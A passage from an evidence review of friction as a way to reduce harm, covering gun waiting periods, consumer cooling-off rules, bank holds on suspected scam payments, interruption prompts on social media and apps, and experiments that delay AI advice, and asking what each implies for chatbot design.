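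In August 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held in that case, *Ortega v. Grisham*, that the wait probably violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The full court later declined to rehear the case, despite a dissenting opinion that the decision ignored important questions of public safety. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Ortega Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) then stopped the state from enforcing the wait against the two residents, and a final judgment in August 2026 did the same. Everyone else still had to wait, and the governor's office said it would almost certainly appeal.

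On 20 November, NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, announced that New Mexico's attorney general had agreed to a preliminary injunction in an NRA challenge to the state's waiting-period law. Four days later, Edwards (2026) reported on a gun-rights website that a federal court had halted the waiting period.

Another appeals court, the First Circuit, disagreed. In April 2026 it found Maine's 72-hour wait "likely constitutional" and reversed an order blocking it, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72 Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026). The challengers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between the two courts, but it declined in October, according to Edwards's *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* (2026). That decision left Maine's law in force but did not settle the question for other states.

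Colorado was still defending its three-day wait in court in August (Knighton, 2026, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*). Florida's attorney general declared that state's waiting periods unconstitutional in June and stopped enforcing them (Edwards, 2026, *Florida Attorney General Says State's Waiting Period Laws Are Unconstitutional*). But in November a federal judge refused to let that concession decide the matter, according to the conservative site Townhall (Charles, 2026, *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*).

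Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) explains that courts in these cases must first ask whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what the person wants to do and, if it does, whether the restriction fits the country's history of gun regulation. Whether waiting periods save lives does not decide the cases. New Mexico argued that the right to keep and bear arms does not include getting a new gun instantly, and the NRA replied that "a right delayed is a right denied". The rulings may still help researchers, because the effect of the delay will be easier to isolate if some states lose their waiting periods, others keep them, and background checks stay the same.

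### From days to seconds

Even if waiting periods prevent a tenth of gun suicides, that is little evidence that a chatbot can prevent harm by pausing for ten seconds before it replies. The pause doesn't delay access to anything lethal, and a user can open another chatbot far more easily than a gun buyer can drive 50 miles to a shop in another state.

The closest parallel in AI would be an assistant that buys things for a user and holds dangerous purchases for several days. This would resemble a gun waiting period much more than slowing the conversation would, provided the user could not easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

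## Do cooling-off rules and payment delays protect consumers?

In 1968, the US House of Representatives voted, without debate, to require lenders to disclose the terms of a loan secured on a borrower's home three days before the borrower committed to it. The final law instead let borrowers cancel within three days after committing. Sovern (2014) notes in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that the congressional negotiators' official report gives no reason for the change.

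That replaced a waiting period with a right to withdraw, so the lender now benefited if the borrower did nothing. Consumer law uses both designs today, so we can ask which protects people.

### How often do people cancel?

Since 1974, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has let people who buy from a door-to-door seller cancel within three days. Its supporters worried about high-pressure selling. Maryland's attorney general gave Congress one company's script for selling a camera package, in which the seller first quotes a price of $9.97 a year. The seller then remarks that other customers found it silly to drag out such small payments, and asks whether the buyer could send $9.97 a month for 15 months instead. Supporters hoped that buyers would see through such tactics once the seller had left.

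Buyers rarely use their right to cancel, according to a 2010 phone survey of businesses. Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors. Of the 155 that said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. But nearly 90% of the businesses called did not take part, and the pushiest sellers may well have been among them.

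A survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC in 1981 found no one who had used the three-day cooling-off rule. This may be partly because 78% of the buyers were very satisfied, and 82% did not receive their goods until after the three days were over, which left them little chance to be disappointed in time. In a companion survey of direct-selling companies, only 2% of executives thought the rule had increased cancellations. Most of those who knew their company's practice before the rule said the company had already let customers cancel.

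The European Union gives people who buy online or on the doorstep 14 days to cancel. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery, so buyers can examine the product before deciding whether to keep it. The rule therefore protects people who bought something unseen as much as those who bought under sales pressure, and people seem more willing to undo a purchase when they have a physical product to find fault with. Sovern reports that American shops took back goods worth almost 9% of their sales in 2012, though that figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud.

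### Why people keep what they regret buying

Some buyers don't know they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who gave only written notice said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers who volunteer the information probably differ in other ways too, so the spoken notice may not explain the whole gap. Even among sellers who told buyers aloud, 57% said that either no buyers cancelled or fewer than 1% did.

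People also become attached to what they own. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a candy bar, and about 90% of each group refused to swap. In another, holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like the restaurant more, so the attachment can start before the goods arrive.

Buyers may also fail to cancel out of inertia, which the present-bias model can explain without assuming any attachment to the purchase. Suppose that cancelling would save a buyer 10 next month but requires 8 worth of effort today in phone calls and paperwork, and that β is again 0.7. Cancelling today is worth 0.7·10 − 8 = −1, so the buyer puts it off. Cancelling tomorrow is worth 0.7·(10 − 8) = 1.4, so they intend to do it then. They make the same calculation every day until the right to cancel expires. In June 2026, an EU directive began requiring online sellers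 to provide a withdrawal button. If cancellations rise noticeably, hassle was probably part of the problem.

The right to cancel may even help sellers. Sovern cites research suggesting that people buy things they are unsure about because they expect to cancel if necessary, and then don't get round to it. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* adds that people tend to return favours and stay consistent with earlier choices. A seller who volunteers an easy way out may seem to be doing the buyer a favour. However, only 31% of the sellers in Sovern's survey thought the right made people more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not.

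### Can a right work if nobody uses it?

The right to cancel could protect consumers even if few use it, by deterring sellers from offering bad deals. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that low use could mean that businesses offer better deals, or that the right does no good.

Suppose that a gentle pitch makes 10 sales per 100 visits and a pushy one makes 15, that each sale earns $100, and that each cancellation costs the seller $50. (These numbers are invented.) If a share q of the pushy seller's customers cancel, the seller earns

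15·(100·(1 − q) − 50·q) = 1,500 − 2,250q

dollars. This is less than the gentle seller's $1,000 only if q is above 22%. With 2% cancelling, being pushy pays very well, which is roughly why Sovern doubts that unscrupulous sellers fear something so rare.

But the surveys don't measure q, the cancellation rate a seller would face after going back to the hard sell. They measure cancellations among sellers who have had decades to adapt. If deterrence worked perfectly, hardly any sellers would be pushy and hardly any customers would cancel. Low use of the right to cancel is therefore compatible with both complete success and complete failure.

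To determine whether cooling-off laws reduce hard selling, researchers would have to measure it before and after a law took effect, with a comparison group. Sovern's review includes no such study. At the FTC's hearings in 1971, officials from several states said that complaints had dropped sharply after their states passed such laws. But Michigan's consumer council had received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in the past year despite the state's existing law, and the buyer had asked to cancel within three days in only seven of those cases. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) shows how researchers could use market data to judge such policies. In its theoretical model, where buyers may wrongly assume that their present tastes will last, neither a compulsory cooling-off period nor a return policy always benefits consumers.

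More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing. A bigger risk than the cost to sellers is that lawmakers will think they have dealt with a problem when they haven't.

### A day's wait before investing

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) put the delay before the purchase. Since February 2023, firms selling certain high-risk investments directly to the public have had to wait 24 hours before showing an offer to a customer who asks to see it, according to JD Supra. The FCA extended the wait to first-time buyers of cryptoassets in October 2023, Professional Adviser reported. The wait is called a cooling-off period, the same name used for the right to cancel after a purchase, and this immediately caused confusion. Financial Planning Today's *FCA to impose 24 hour cooling off period on crypto* wrongly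 reported that new investors could change their minds within 24 hours "and get their money back", when the rule actually prevents them from investing until the 24 hours have passed.

Under this design, a customer who does nothing does not buy, but the design fits poorly with the best experiment on waiting. In *Waiting to Choose*, an hour's wait made people more patient only if they had already seen the options, whereas the FCA's customers wait a day before they see the offer. Someone who has decided to buy bitcoin knows roughly what the offer will be, so they may still use the time to think. Showing the offer first and delaying the purchase would make that easier, though the customer would then have the sales material throughout the wait.

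The FCA's own experiments instead tested risk warnings and extra steps for investors. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* describes one that compared the standard risk warning with versions that stressed possible losses or pointed out that few people buy such investments. Another added questions and answers about the main risks, and steps such as ticking boxes. A research note, *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (2022), concluded that interruptions like these let people pause, read and reflect. Its researchers measured how well people understood the risks, how risky they thought the investment was, whether they would recommend it to a friend and whether they looked up more information. A companion note, *To certify or not to certify* (2022), tested extra steps in the form investors use to declare that they are eligible to buy.

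All of these steps take seconds or minutes, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of a day's wait. People who understand the risks better may still lose as much money.

A compulsory wait also delays people who won't regret their decision. Sovern recounts that a 1974 law, RESPA, made American home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Buyers who wanted to move in mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law.

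### Holding only the suspicious payments

Banks can avoid most of that anger by delaying only payments that look like fraud. In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. British victims lost £316 million this way in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold payments they suspect are fraudulent. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lists three conditions: the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day, it must need more time to contact the customer or someone else relevant, and it must not hold the payment longer than necessary. The bank can add up to 72 hours to the usual processing time, for a total of up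 to four business days, according to Foot Anstey's *HM Treasury publishes final draft of payment delay legislation*. Banks don't have to use this power, according to the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024).

Nobody seems to know how much fraud these payment delays prevent. Before the law passed, the Treasury asked UK Finance, the banks' trade body, for any analysis of how the length of a delay affected the amount of fraud prevented. UK Finance began its reply by repeating that scams need a multi-layered response. Many of the firms that commented on the FCA's draft guidance asked how it would evaluate and monitor the delays (FCA, 2024). In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked how often banks had used the power to delay payments and how many frauds this had interrupted. The Treasury minister replied that the Treasury does not collect data on this (Blake, 2026, *Payments*).

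The best recent evidence on British scam losses comes from an evaluation of a different policy. Also in October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator started requiring banks to reimburse most victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) compared the following nine months with April to December 2023 and found that losses from comparable scams had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Frontier attributes much of this to the reimbursement rule, which gave banks a financial reason to stop scams, and notes that the banks with the highest scam rates improved most. The improvement at those banks is weaker evidence than it seems, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

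Frontier's evaluation left out the payment-delay law, which was in force for nearly all of those nine months. Holds may therefore have contributed to the fall, along with better monitoring and more targeted warnings. Some fraud probably also moved to international payments, which the reimbursement rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving these payments rose by £39 million a year, more than half of what the fall saved.

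UK Finance, however, found that losses rose by 19% in 2025. It explains that Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. The two sets of figures also cover different periods. But losses rose again in the first half of 2026, so it is hard to argue that the power to delay payments has brought scams under control.

American laws on older people's investments provide stronger evidence. A model law from 2016 lets investment advisers and brokers hold a suspicious payout for 15 to 25 days and call someone the client trusts. Thirty states had adopted similar provisions by the end of 2020. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, used the different adoption dates to make a difference-in-differences comparison, the method behind most of the gun studies. They found that financial firms'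 reports of suspected exploitation fell after states adopted the provisions, and fell further in the second year.

The size of the drop is less clear. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, estimated a drop of 4% to 6% in suspected cases, while *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a Rice Business Wisdom interview with two of the researchers, gives about 15%. Reports are also an awkward measure, because an adviser who clears up a suspicious case with one phone call may not file one. Carlin and colleagues therefore also looked at crimes recorded by the police, and found that financial crimes against older people fell too, especially those involving large sums. Complaints against advisers did not rise.

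We can't attribute the laws' effect to the hold alone, because the head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that in nine cases out of ten, firms called the trusted contact and treated the hold as a last resort. The study also doesn't show how much money the laws saved, because it counted cases.

### When the fraudster is still on the phone

Many of the people who exploit older investors are relatives or carers, who can take their time, but a telephone scammer usually has to hurry because the victim might talk to somebody else. Carlin and colleagues describe the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller says a grandson is in jail and needs money immediately. With AI voice cloning, the caller can sound like the grandson.

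Scam calls are the consumer case closest to a fast conversation with a chatbot, because the caller answers every doubt as it comes up. The victim can also lose a lot of money before anyone else notices. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, made 15 transfers totalling about US$25 million after a video call with what turned out to be AI-generated copies of colleagues. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour.

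Warnings can work well when nobody is urging people to ignore them. Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong (2008) sent people fake phishing emails and tested whether they heeded their browser's warning about the linked site. When the warning blocked the page and made them choose, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a warning that didn't block the page. Nobody was coaching these participants, but a scammer on the phone can tell a victim to expect a warning, call it routine, and say which button to press.

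Warning people before the call may be more promising. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) had people phone past fraud victims to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called the victims and pitched a mock scam. Fewer of those who had been warned fully accepted the offer, even if the warning had described a different scam. The warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but it lost some of its effect over time. Because the victims had a real conversation with a skilled seller, the study is better evidence about live fraud than the browser experiment, although nobody lost money and the caller presumably pushed less hard than a criminal would.

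A hold that the victim can't waive delays the payment even if the victim believes everything the caller says. If Arup's bank had held the first transfer for a day, the employee would have had time to check with head office, which is reportedly how the fraud was discovered. But the scammer can also use the delay to call again and keep up the pressure, or to coach the victim on what to tell the bank. Whether a hold prevents the loss therefore depends largely on whether someone other than the scammer reaches the victim before it ends.

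Singapore has gone further than most countries. After criminals stole S$13.7 million from 790 customers of the bank OCBC, the authorities introduced a delay of at least 12 hours in 2022 before a new digital token, the software that approves payments on a phone, starts working. Scam losses still reached a record of about S$1.1 billion in 2024. That total is a poor measure of the delay, which is aimed at criminals who take over an account, because most victims made the transfers themselves. Two measures from 2025 are meant to protect those victims. The police can now order banks to restrict someone's account for up to 30 days if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer, even if the person objects. Banks also hold for 24 hours, or reject, transfers that would quickly drain more than half of a large account. The effects of the two measures will be difficult to separate because they started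 within months of each other.

A hold of a few days is unlikely to help much when the deception has lasted for weeks, and PYMNTS notes that this is true of a substantial share of scams. A victim who has spent two months falling in love with a scammer will probably still be in love a few days later. These slower frauds may be a growing part of the problem. UK Finance (2026) reports that British losses from impersonation scams fell to a record low in 2025, while losses from frauds that often start online, such as fake goods and services, rose.

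Of these designs, the targeted hold combined with a call to someone the victim trusts has the best evidence that it reduces harm. Withdrawal rights, the FCA's 24-hour wait and the British payment delay are well documented as rules, but the evidence that they save anyone money is much weaker. If most of the benefit of the combined design comes from the phone call, a chatbot that only locks a user out for ten minutes is using the less effective part.

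## Can a short prompt stop a hostile message or a compulsive click?

A bank can hold a suspicious payment for days, but few people would use a social network that held their replies that long. Platforms and app developers trying to discourage insults or aimless scrolling have mostly used interruptions lasting a few seconds. Rage doesn't fade that quickly, so if these interruptions work, it is probably because they make people notice what they are doing, give them information, or inconvenience them.

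### Asking people to reconsider a reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the largest test, a six-week randomised trial on Twitter (now X) in early 2021. It included 219,052 users who had written a reply in English that an algorithm rated as probably offensive. Before the reply went out, half of them saw a message that showed what they had written and let them send, edit or delete it, with no enforced wait. The other half posted as usual.

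Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 were milder, 3 were worse and 60 were just as offensive. Of those 60, 23 had no real change and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. A rough calculation accounts for the difference. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and the average user in the prompted group wrote only 1.94 replies that qualified for one. Users cancelled 9% of these and revised about another 7% so that independent readers no longer found them offensive, which removed about 0.31 offensive replies per user. They also wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying replies than the other group.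 The total, 0.43, is close to the measured difference of 0.40, so perhaps a quarter of the effect came from offensive replies that people never drafted.

Katsaros and colleagues see this as a lasting change in behaviour. The number of users who went on to write a fifth qualifying reply was 12.9% lower in the prompted group. (The paper's discussion gives 20%, which doesn't match its table.) But the prompts were still running, so the trial can't show whether the change would last without them. A simpler explanation is that someone who cancels the first insult in a quarrel may get no angry answer, and so has no reason to write a second.

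There is a little direct evidence that the prompt reduces escalation. Of the replies that other people sent to qualifying tweets, 2.9% were offensive in the prompted group and 3.1% in the other (p = 0.02). But this comparison covers only posted tweets, and the prompt had already kept some tweets in one group from being posted. Leaving those out could create a small difference by itself, as could leaving out the people who missed the deadline in the cooperation experiments.

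The trial provides little evidence about regret. Prompted users later deleted about 18 tweets each, as many as everyone else. But the average user cancelled only about 0.17 replies. Even if users would otherwise have posted and later deleted all of these, deletions would have fallen by 1%, too little for the study to detect.

All three researchers worked for Twitter, which also paid for the study. Random assignment and the very large sample still make the 6.4% one of the more trustworthy figures on designed friction. The benefit is modest, but achieving it takes few resources.

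Longer interventions after the event haven't clearly done better. In *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot about it. In this experiment of 893 people, they found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month compared with a control group. An experiment of that size could easily miss a 6% fall, so the result doesn't prove that intervening helps only before posting. In another experiment, *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), cues that encouraged curiosity made users' posts slightly less toxic but didn't significantly change the toxicity of their comments, where arguments usually develop.

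### Warning people that a conversation is getting tense

Twitter's algorithm judged replies one at a time, but the browser extension ConvoWizard estimates whether a whole conversation is about to turn uncivil, which makes it more relevant to escalation. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested it on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. The extension warns users who start replying in a tense discussion. It then scores their draft every five seconds, turning the background red if the reply would probably raise the tension and green if it would lower it.

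In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for a month, and 54% of those who answered the question said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. Only 14 people finished the second phase, a two-month experiment in which the extension was active in a random half of the discussions. In tense discussions, they spent an average of 190 seconds on a reply with the warnings and 174 without. Their drafts became slightly less risky as they wrote with the warnings and slightly more risky without them, but the correlations between writing time and risk were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05).

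The direction of the effect is encouraging, but the same algorithm scored the drafts and coloured the screen. One participant "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange", which may have made the reply kinder or only changed its score. The experiment measured drafts, so we don't know whether fewer quarrels followed. The participants were also especially receptive, since they had volunteered to install a civility tool on a forum devoted to civil debate.

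ConvoWizard can only warn one side of a quarrel and hope, whereas a chatbot company can also make the other side's replies calmer.

### What does the work when an app makes people wait?

The app one sec is for people who keep opening Instagram without meaning to. When they tap an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec makes them wait, usually for six seconds with a breathing animation, and then lets them choose whether to continue.

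In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. The researchers reported that openings fell by 57% overall.

The study had no comparison group, and people probably install an app like this when their phone use bothers them most, so some of the fall might have happened without the app. Riedel developed the app, one sec, and its website lists Grüning as lead scientist.

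The follow-up experiment is more informative because it tested the parts separately. The researchers offered 500 people online a series of viral video clips and varied whether they faced a delay, a message asking them to think about their choice, or an explicit option not to watch. The option not to watch reduced viewing most. The delay also reduced it, but the message had no detectable effect.

The prompt helped mainly by giving people a convenient moment to say no. It seems to have worked more by interrupting a habit than by giving people information they lacked. Similarly, in the Norwegian gambling experiment, a log-out button lengthened players' breaks, while figures on their spending had almost no effect. A chatbot user can always close the window, but the screen rarely presents leaving and continuing as equal choices.

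The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a trial of the app one sec with 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17. For the first two weeks, the app only recorded their use. The authority then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three versions of the app for four weeks.

| What the app did | How often | Teenagers backed out | Change in daily time on social media |
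|---|---|---|---|
| Made them wait six seconds | At every opening | 27.6% of the time | −36% |
| Asked how long they planned to stay, and reminded them when the time was up | At every opening | 22.6% | −31% |
| Asked why they were opening the app and how they felt | At every fifth opening | 13.8% | Little change |

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, an academic analysis of the same trial, reports slightly larger reductions of 38% and 34% for the first two versions. Every group received an intervention, but the third group's use barely changed, so the season or the feeling of being watched is unlikely to explain a fall of a third in the others. The trial is not a fair test of waiting against reflection, though, because a prompt shown at every fifth opening prevents fewer than 3% of openings if people back out 13.8% of the time they see it.

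In the waiting group, the button for backing out appeared only after the six seconds. People who used it had already sat through the wait, so impatience alone doesn't explain why they left. But the number of sessions fell by 59%, far more than the 28% of openings the group abandoned at the prompt. Much of the drop must have come from people not trying to open the app at all, perhaps because the wait had made a quick check less worthwhile. Annoyance may therefore explain a good deal of the effect.

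The remaining sessions were 40% longer on average. This hardly matters for social media, since total time still fell, but it might matter for chatbots, because the worst failures seem to come in long conversations. A delay when the user opens the app could lead to fewer but longer conversations, and it would not help someone already five hours into one.

The teenagers' well-being and their satisfaction with social media didn't change. The trial recorded only the apps that participants had linked to one sec on their phones, so they may have moved some of their social media use to a laptop.

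The authority notes that TikTok's reminders about daily time limits seem to have had little effect on teenagers. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a systematic review also found that strong lockouts worked better than notifications, although users often found rigid restrictions frustrating.

### Warning people who search for illegal material

Some prompts are meant to frighten people as well as interrupt them. Since 2021, Pornhub has shown a warning to people in the UK who search for terms associated with sexual images of children. In March 2022 it added a scripted chatbot that refers them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The list behind the warning contains more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*.

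In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues examined about 4.4 million warnings. They found that searches that triggered warnings became less common over the project, and that almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. They interpret this as a sign that people stopped after being warned.

The warnings may have deterred people, but we don't know how many would have stopped after one search anyway. The company supplied no data from before the warnings began, and the study had no comparison country. The study identified sessions by browser cookie, so anyone who switched to private browsing would count as somebody new. People may also have gone to other sites, or learnt that Pornhub's search box wouldn't find what they wanted. Some of the banned terms are ambiguous, so not everyone who saw the warning was looking for something illegal.

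Scanlan and colleagues also tried to isolate the chatbot's effect by comparing three Julys. In 2021, with only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The figure was 0.080% in 2022, with the chatbot, and 0.088% in 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for most of the month. The small rise in 2023 is consistent with the chatbot helping a little. But Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the previous three months, and many other things can change from one July to the next.

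The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information about support, roughly one for every 1,700 appearances. The evaluators traced at least 68 calls and chats from 46 people to the chatbot. More than 99.8% of sessions never triggered the warning, so it barely affected ordinary users. When the harm is this serious, a targeted prompt can be worth having even if nearly everyone ignores its offer of help.

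### Do people stop noticing?

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from computer security. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they saw the same warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded fewer and fewer warnings about risky permissions. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance, so variation seems to preserve attention, at least for a few weeks.

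Twitter's prompt also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that. Even people who went on to trigger five or more prompts were as likely as anyone else to cancel at the first one. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording and design over time.

However, a falling response rate doesn't always mean that people have stopped paying attention. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed records from 1,039 users of the app one sec, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Over time, people tried to open restricted apps less often, but they also backed out of a smaller share of their attempts.

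Suppose someone opens an app 20 times a day, 10 times out of habit and 10 times for a reason. When a prompt interrupts them, they back out of 80% of the habitual openings and 10% of the others, so they abandon 9 out of 20, or 45%. If the prompt then reduces their habitual openings to 3 a day, they abandon 3.4 out of 13, or 26%. The prompt appears to have lost almost half its effect, although it works as well as ever on each kind of opening.

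Some users described this change, saying they now opened apps on purpose. Others had got used to waiting, and one called the delay "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". We can't tell from the data how common each reaction was. The researchers also recruited through a banner inside one sec, so the study missed anyone who had already deleted the app in irritation.

In the Danish trial, teenagers abandoned the largest share of openings on the first day. That share then settled at a lower level, but the reduction in daily use lasted for all four weeks. The effects of gentler prompts may fade sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a study of prompts built into iPhones that people could easily opt out of, found that old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

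Showing fewer prompts may help as much as redesigning them. More than 60% of ConvoWizard's users reported false alarms as a common problem, and one stopped paying much attention because the feedback kept flipping back and forth. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a system that adapted the timing of its interruptions and did better than fixed rules. The Pornhub evaluators' slides, *reThink Chatbot*, recommend changing the warning page because its effect diminished. Pornhub had changed the text during the project, but the changes came too close together for the evaluators to tell what each one did.

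### Choosing the friction or having it imposed

*Citizens Versus the Internet* describes "self-nudging", in which people set up their own defaults, reminders and obstacles. Users of one sec did this, but Twitter users didn't ask for the prompts they saw. The Danish teenagers were in between, since they volunteered and received an incentive but didn't choose their version.

This probably helps explain why one sec's effects look so much larger than Twitter's, although the two studies measured different things. People who install an app like one sec want it to stop them, whereas someone who has just written an insult wants to send it and may see the prompt as taking the other person's side.

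When people choose friction for themselves, they can also turn it off. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* examined an app in which 252 of the 472 people who still checked in every day no longer received any prompts, because they had switched them off or set their limits too high to trigger them. Among Haliburton and colleagues' users, 27% stopped using one sec for at least two days at some point. When they came back, they tried to open restricted apps very often at first, apparently because the habit had persisted, and then the rate dropped again.

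Even if a prompt reduces app use, it may not teach self-control. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that interrupts people when they reach limits they set themselves. Participants spent less time on the apps they found most problematic but did not become significantly more confident that they could control their use.

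Voluntary tools also reach only those who want them. If 10% of users install something that cuts their openings by 57%, and they are otherwise typical, openings across all users fall by 5.7%. A prompt imposed on everyone that cuts openings by only 6% does slightly more. The people who would benefit most from friction in a chatbot may also be the least likely to ask for it, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth to them doesn't think of the conversation as a bad habit.

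A compromise is to let people choose while they are calm and make the choice hard to reverse when they aren't, like Laibson's asset that takes time to sell. A user could decide in the afternoon that a chatbot should stop at midnight, and any change to that setting would take effect a day later. The limit would last through one bad night, but it would only help someone who had anticipated the problem.

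## Does slowing an AI's answers make people think harder?

A chatbot company can add friction just by delaying its answers. If people think while they wait and then read the answer more critically, the delay could reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Over-reliance is a different problem from rage or craving, and a delay of a few seconds might help with it.

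### Before chatbots

Before ChatGPT existed, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggested in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that speed may be the wrong goal for an algorithm that helps people make important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithms responded more slowly, people followed the good ones more and the bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's estimates with their own. It is encouraging that they followed bad algorithms less, because a delay that only made people more trusting would have had the opposite effect.

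Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI offered advice but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to ask for the advice, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.

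| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Commit, click or wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Bad advice did a lot of damage, and the three designs undid a little less than half of it. Their effects did not differ significantly, so waiting may have worked about as well as committing to an answer, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

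The designs didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that when it was right, people who got its advice without delay found the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the other designs. This gap could be due to chance, but people who had to stop and think may have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

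Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. That could discourage companies from using such designs, although the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the three slower designs 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, and the difference was not statistically significant. The slower designs seemed to be most helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, who are presumably not the users who most need help.

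Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied how long people had to decide after seeing an AI's advice. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, told them the AI was 85% accurate, and then planted errors in its predictions. People disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval implies that the extra 15 seconds added between 1.5 and 27 percentage points.

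A pilot test had suggested that people needed at least about 10 seconds to do the task. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that rushing people is harmful than that slowing them down is helpful. Chatbot users can already spend as long as they like on an answer.

### Two, nine or twenty seconds

Felicia Tan and colleagues tested delays with a chatbot in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They randomly assigned 240 Americans, all regular AI users, to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o began to appear. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor and could not send another message. The text then arrived at the same speed for everyone. About half the participants did three creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school collaboration tool. The rest did three advice tasks, such as improving an email to a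 friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

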